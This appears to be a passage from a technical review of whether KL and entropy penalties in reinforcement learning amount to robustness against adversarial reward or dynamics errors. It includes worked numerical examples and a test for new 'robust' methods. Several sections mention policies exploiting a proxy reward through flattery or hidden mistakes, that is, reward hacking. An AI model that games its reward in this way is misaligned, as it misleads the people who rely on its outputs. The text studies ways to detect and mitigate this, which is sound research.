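Brekelmans and colleagues prove that the worst-case change under an entropy bonus never lowers any reward. On this reading, the policy is robust only to rewards that turn out higher than expected, which is not what people usually want from robustness. The guaranteed value of 1.313 is also higher than either original reward.

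This difference led to a dispute about whether more regularization makes a policy more robust. In 2019, Eysenbach and Levine found that a larger entropy weight shrinks the set of rewards and concluded, with some surprise, that it makes the policy less robust. For example, with two responses, an adversary that raises both rewards equally must raise them by at least $\beta \log 2$, so a larger $\beta$ excludes more of the rewards near the original. Brekelmans and colleagues lower every reward in the set by $\beta \log 2$, which gives the KL set. That set grows with $\beta$, so they conclude that more regularization makes a policy more robust.

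Both are right about their own sets, but the size of a set doesn't determine which policy is more robust. The larger KL set comes with a lower guaranteed value, 0.620 at $\beta = 1$ compared with 0.931 at $\beta = 0.1$. A developer would rather know how the two policies perform on the same true reward. The policy for $\beta = 0.1$ gives A almost every time. If the true rewards are 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B, it earns 0.50 and the policy for $\beta = 1$ earns 0.61. If B's true reward is 0 instead, they earn 0.50 and 0.37. More regularization helps exactly when B is truly better than A, and neither set indicates how likely that is.

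For changed dynamics, Eysenbach and Levine came to the opposite conclusion in 2021. They proved that the adversary's budget is at least as large as the policy's entropy, so a larger entropy weight should protect against more changes. But their definition of the budget also includes a troublesome constant. With finitely many states and actions, even unchanged dynamics use up log(number of actions × number of states) at each step. The budget they derive is the entropy of the policy plus the entropy of the next state, which reaches that level only if both the action and the next state are completely random. The set of dynamics within the budget therefore normally excludes the environment the agent trained in. Larger entropy weights did help in their robot experiments, but this set is a poor explanation of why.

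Even the KL penalty alone has more than one implied adversary. Derman and colleagues limit the change to each response's reward separately. For the 73/27 policy, their set contains the rewards that give A and B at least 0.620 each, which excludes the proxy because it gives B a reward of 0. The larger set that Brekelmans and colleagues derive includes the proxy and other rewards missing from the smaller set, such as 0.412 for A and 1.609 for B.

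Derman and colleagues object that the larger set could produce overly cautious solutions if an algorithm only approximates the adversary. That matters for methods that compute an adversary. Developers who train with the KL penalty don't compute one, so the choice of set affects what they can claim about the model but doesn't change the model.

One can also produce new sets by multiplying every reward in a set by the same positive number, or by adding the same constant to all of them. Eysenbach and Levine point out that these changes leave the robust policy unchanged. The policy then has the best worst case for each of these sets separately, but not necessarily for all of them combined.

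### Derivations without an adversary

Bayes' rule gives the same policy as the KL penalty. If the reference policy is the prior over responses and $e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$ is proportional to the likelihood that response $y$ is a success, then the posterior is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$, which is the best penalized policy. With a 50/50 prior, rewards of 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$, the posterior probability of A is 0.731, as before.

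Many papers justify entropy regularization through this link to probabilistic inference, but Eysenbach and Levine find that justification unconvincing. Taken literally, the approach maximizes the logarithm of the average of $e^r$, which favors gambles. A gamble that gives a reward of 0 or 1.9 with equal probability has a lower average than a certain reward of 1, but it scores 1.35 on this measure, while the certain reward scores 1. Researchers avoid the problem by maximizing a lower bound on the likelihood. Eysenbach and Levine think the need for this step suggests that likelihood was the wrong goal.

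Entropy regularization can also be derived from a search problem. An agent is looking for a hidden target, knows only the probability $p_i$ that the target is at option $i$, and forgets every failed attempt. If it tries option $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the expected number of attempts is $\sum_i p_i/\pi_i$, which is lowest when $\pi_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$. Maximum entropy learning with a reward of $\tfrac12 \log p_i$ gives the same policy. Suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8 and in the right jar with probability 0.2. The agent should look left two-thirds of the time, and will need 1.8 attempts on average. If it always looks left, it may never find the cookie. The main weakness of this account is its assumption that the agent forgets. An agent that looks left first and remembers the result needs only 1.2 attempts on average.

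Norm penalties have a Bayesian derivation too. Suppose the targets in a regression contain Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $s^2$. The most probable weights then minimize

$$\sum_i (y_i - \langle w, x_i\rangle)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\,\|w\|_2^2,$$

which is ridge regression. If the noise variance is 4 and the prior variance is 1, the penalty strength is 4. A modeler may know both variances, so robustness isn't the only way to give a penalty's strength a meaning.

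Good results from a penalty therefore don't favor the adversarial account over these others. One common practice even counts against it. Eysenbach and Levine note that many papers train a stochastic policy with an entropy bonus and then evaluate the deterministic version. In the two-response example, the deterministic version always gives A, which lowers the worst-case reward over the KL set from 0.620 to 0.307. If the good results came mainly from hedging against reward errors, removing the randomness should usually make them worse.

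### Choosing a penalty from the expected errors

The criticism so far applies to adversaries that researchers attached to a penalty they already had. A developer can instead write down the likely errors first and then derive the penalty from them. The results of Derman and colleagues allow this in reinforcement learning. The developer chooses a norm and a radius for the reward errors in each state, and the dual norm gives the penalty.

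The choice can matter a lot. Suppose A has an estimated reward of 1.00 and B has 1.05, but B's estimate comes from far fewer trials. The typical errors are $s_A = 0.05$ and $s_B = 0.2$. If the errors $u_A$ and $u_B$ satisfy $(u_A/s_A)^2 + (u_B/s_B)^2 \le 1$, the penalty is

$$\sqrt{s_A^2\pi_A^2 + s_B^2\pi_B^2},$$

and the best policy gives A 88% of the time. An ordinary Euclidean penalty with a strength of 0.1 ignores the difference in the data, and its best policy gives A only 31% of the time.

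Derman and colleagues don't test this use in their maze experiment. They state their results with the Euclidean norm for convenience. In the maze, every action in every state has the same radius, so the reward part of the penalty is the same at each step under any policy.

Supervised learning provides better evidence. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues got far higher worst-group accuracy with strongly regularized group DRO than with standard training, so specifying the groups in advance clearly changed the result. But sampling the same groups equally often, with no adversary, achieved most of that gain, so knowing which groups mattered was probably more important than the worst-case objective. Kim and colleagues did something similar in preference training when they obtained DPO-PRO's penalty by limiting the adversary to the errors they expected.

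### Giving the strength a meaning

The adversary gives a concrete interpretation to the KL penalty's coefficient $\beta$, which is in the same units as the reward. If the reference policy gives a response with probability $p$, the adversary can lower that response's reward by at most $\beta \log(1/p)$. Suppose a developer fears that the reward model overrates by 3 points some response that has probability $10^{-6}$ under the reference policy. Since $\log(10^6) \approx 13.8$, the adversary can lower that response's reward by 3 points only if $\beta$ is at least $3/13.8$, or about 0.22. With $\beta = 0.1$, it can lower the reward by at most 1.4 points.

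Brekelmans and colleagues suggest using uncertainty about a reward to set the penalty strength, and mention learning from human preferences as a possible application, but their experiments only compare several strengths. Eysenbach and Levine concede that someone still has to choose the entropy coefficient. Popular implementations adjust it automatically to reach a target entropy. The 2021 paper reinterprets this target as a minimum budget for the adversary, which does not change the target's value.

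The idea has worked better for sampling error, where statistical theory can set the radius before anyone looks at validation results. For errors in a learned reward, the developer needs an independent estimate of how wrong the reward model is on responses that may be too rare to sample.

### Looking at the worst-case reward

A worst-case reward might also show what a policy is exploiting. The adversary cuts the rewards of the responses the policy has come to rely on, so a developer could read the responses with the largest cuts and check them for flattery or hidden mistakes.

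For the KL penalty, the adversary adds nothing to this procedure. The cut is $\beta$ times the log ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, which a developer can compute directly. Once training has converged, the cut also equals the proxy reward minus a constant for each prompt, so the list ranks the responses to each prompt by proxy score. An excellent answer and a flattering answer to the same prompt receive the same cut if the reward model scores them equally.

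Brekelmans and colleagues use the altered rewards for a different purpose, to check whether training has finished. If the actions in a state differ in value after the adversary's changes, the policy can still improve. They plotted these values for every state and action in their grid world and confirmed that the policies were optimal. But the check doesn't depend on the adversary. Brekelmans and colleagues say that Nachum and co-authors derived the same condition in 2017 and trained policies by penalizing violations of it.

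A worst-case reward would be easier to interpret if it were a weighted sum of recognizable features, such as a car's speed or its distance from other cars. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against the worst reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. For a version in which that reward is such a weighted sum, the paper reports the feature weights during training. These weights would be evidence that interpreting the reward is useful only if they helped a developer find an exploit that was not already obvious from the proxy scores and the policy's behavior.

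### Corrections nobody had guessed

Derman and colleagues complain that the earlier duality results of Husain, Brekelmans and their co-authors justified regularization without producing a new algorithm. Their own work did produce one, with a penalty that grows with the values of the states when the dynamics are uncertain. A developer who was only adjusting an entropy bonus would probably not have found this penalty.

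This penalty also made planning in the maze thousands of times faster than with an earlier robust method. For uncertain rewards, Derman and colleagues derive a training gradient that needs data only from the nominal model, whereas several earlier robust methods had to simulate every model in a finite set. The 2023 paper extends the approach to Q-learning with neural networks and reports that it remains effective in continuous control tasks. But the timing comparison is with another robust method, so it shows that the reduction saves computation but not that the resulting policy beats one trained with an ordinary penalty.

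Group DRO improves results more clearly. The loss term that Sagawa and colleagues added for small groups raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by about 6 points. This term makes sense only when the objective is the worst case over groups, since it has no effect on ordinary training.

### A test for new methods

A reader can start evaluating a new "robust" method by describing its ambiguity set in plain words. The set should include at least one error that someone has a reason to expect, and it should exclude others. It should also include the case in which the proxy is exactly right. The entropy set doesn't include that case, and neither does the set that Derman and colleagues attach to the KL penalty.

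The next step is to change the assumed errors and derive the penalty again. If the method's developers would use the same penalty at the same strength whatever errors they expected, the design did not depend on the adversary.

If the penalty does depend on the errors, an experiment can test whether that dependence is useful. The experimenter adds errors of the expected kind, then errors of another kind, and each time compares the method with an ordinary penalty tuned just as carefully. For the two responses with unequal amounts of data, the experimenter would first add more noise to B's estimate than to A's, then add the same amount to both. The weighted penalty should beat the ordinary one in the first case and lose its advantage in the second. If its advantage is the same in both, something other than the assumed errors explains its success.
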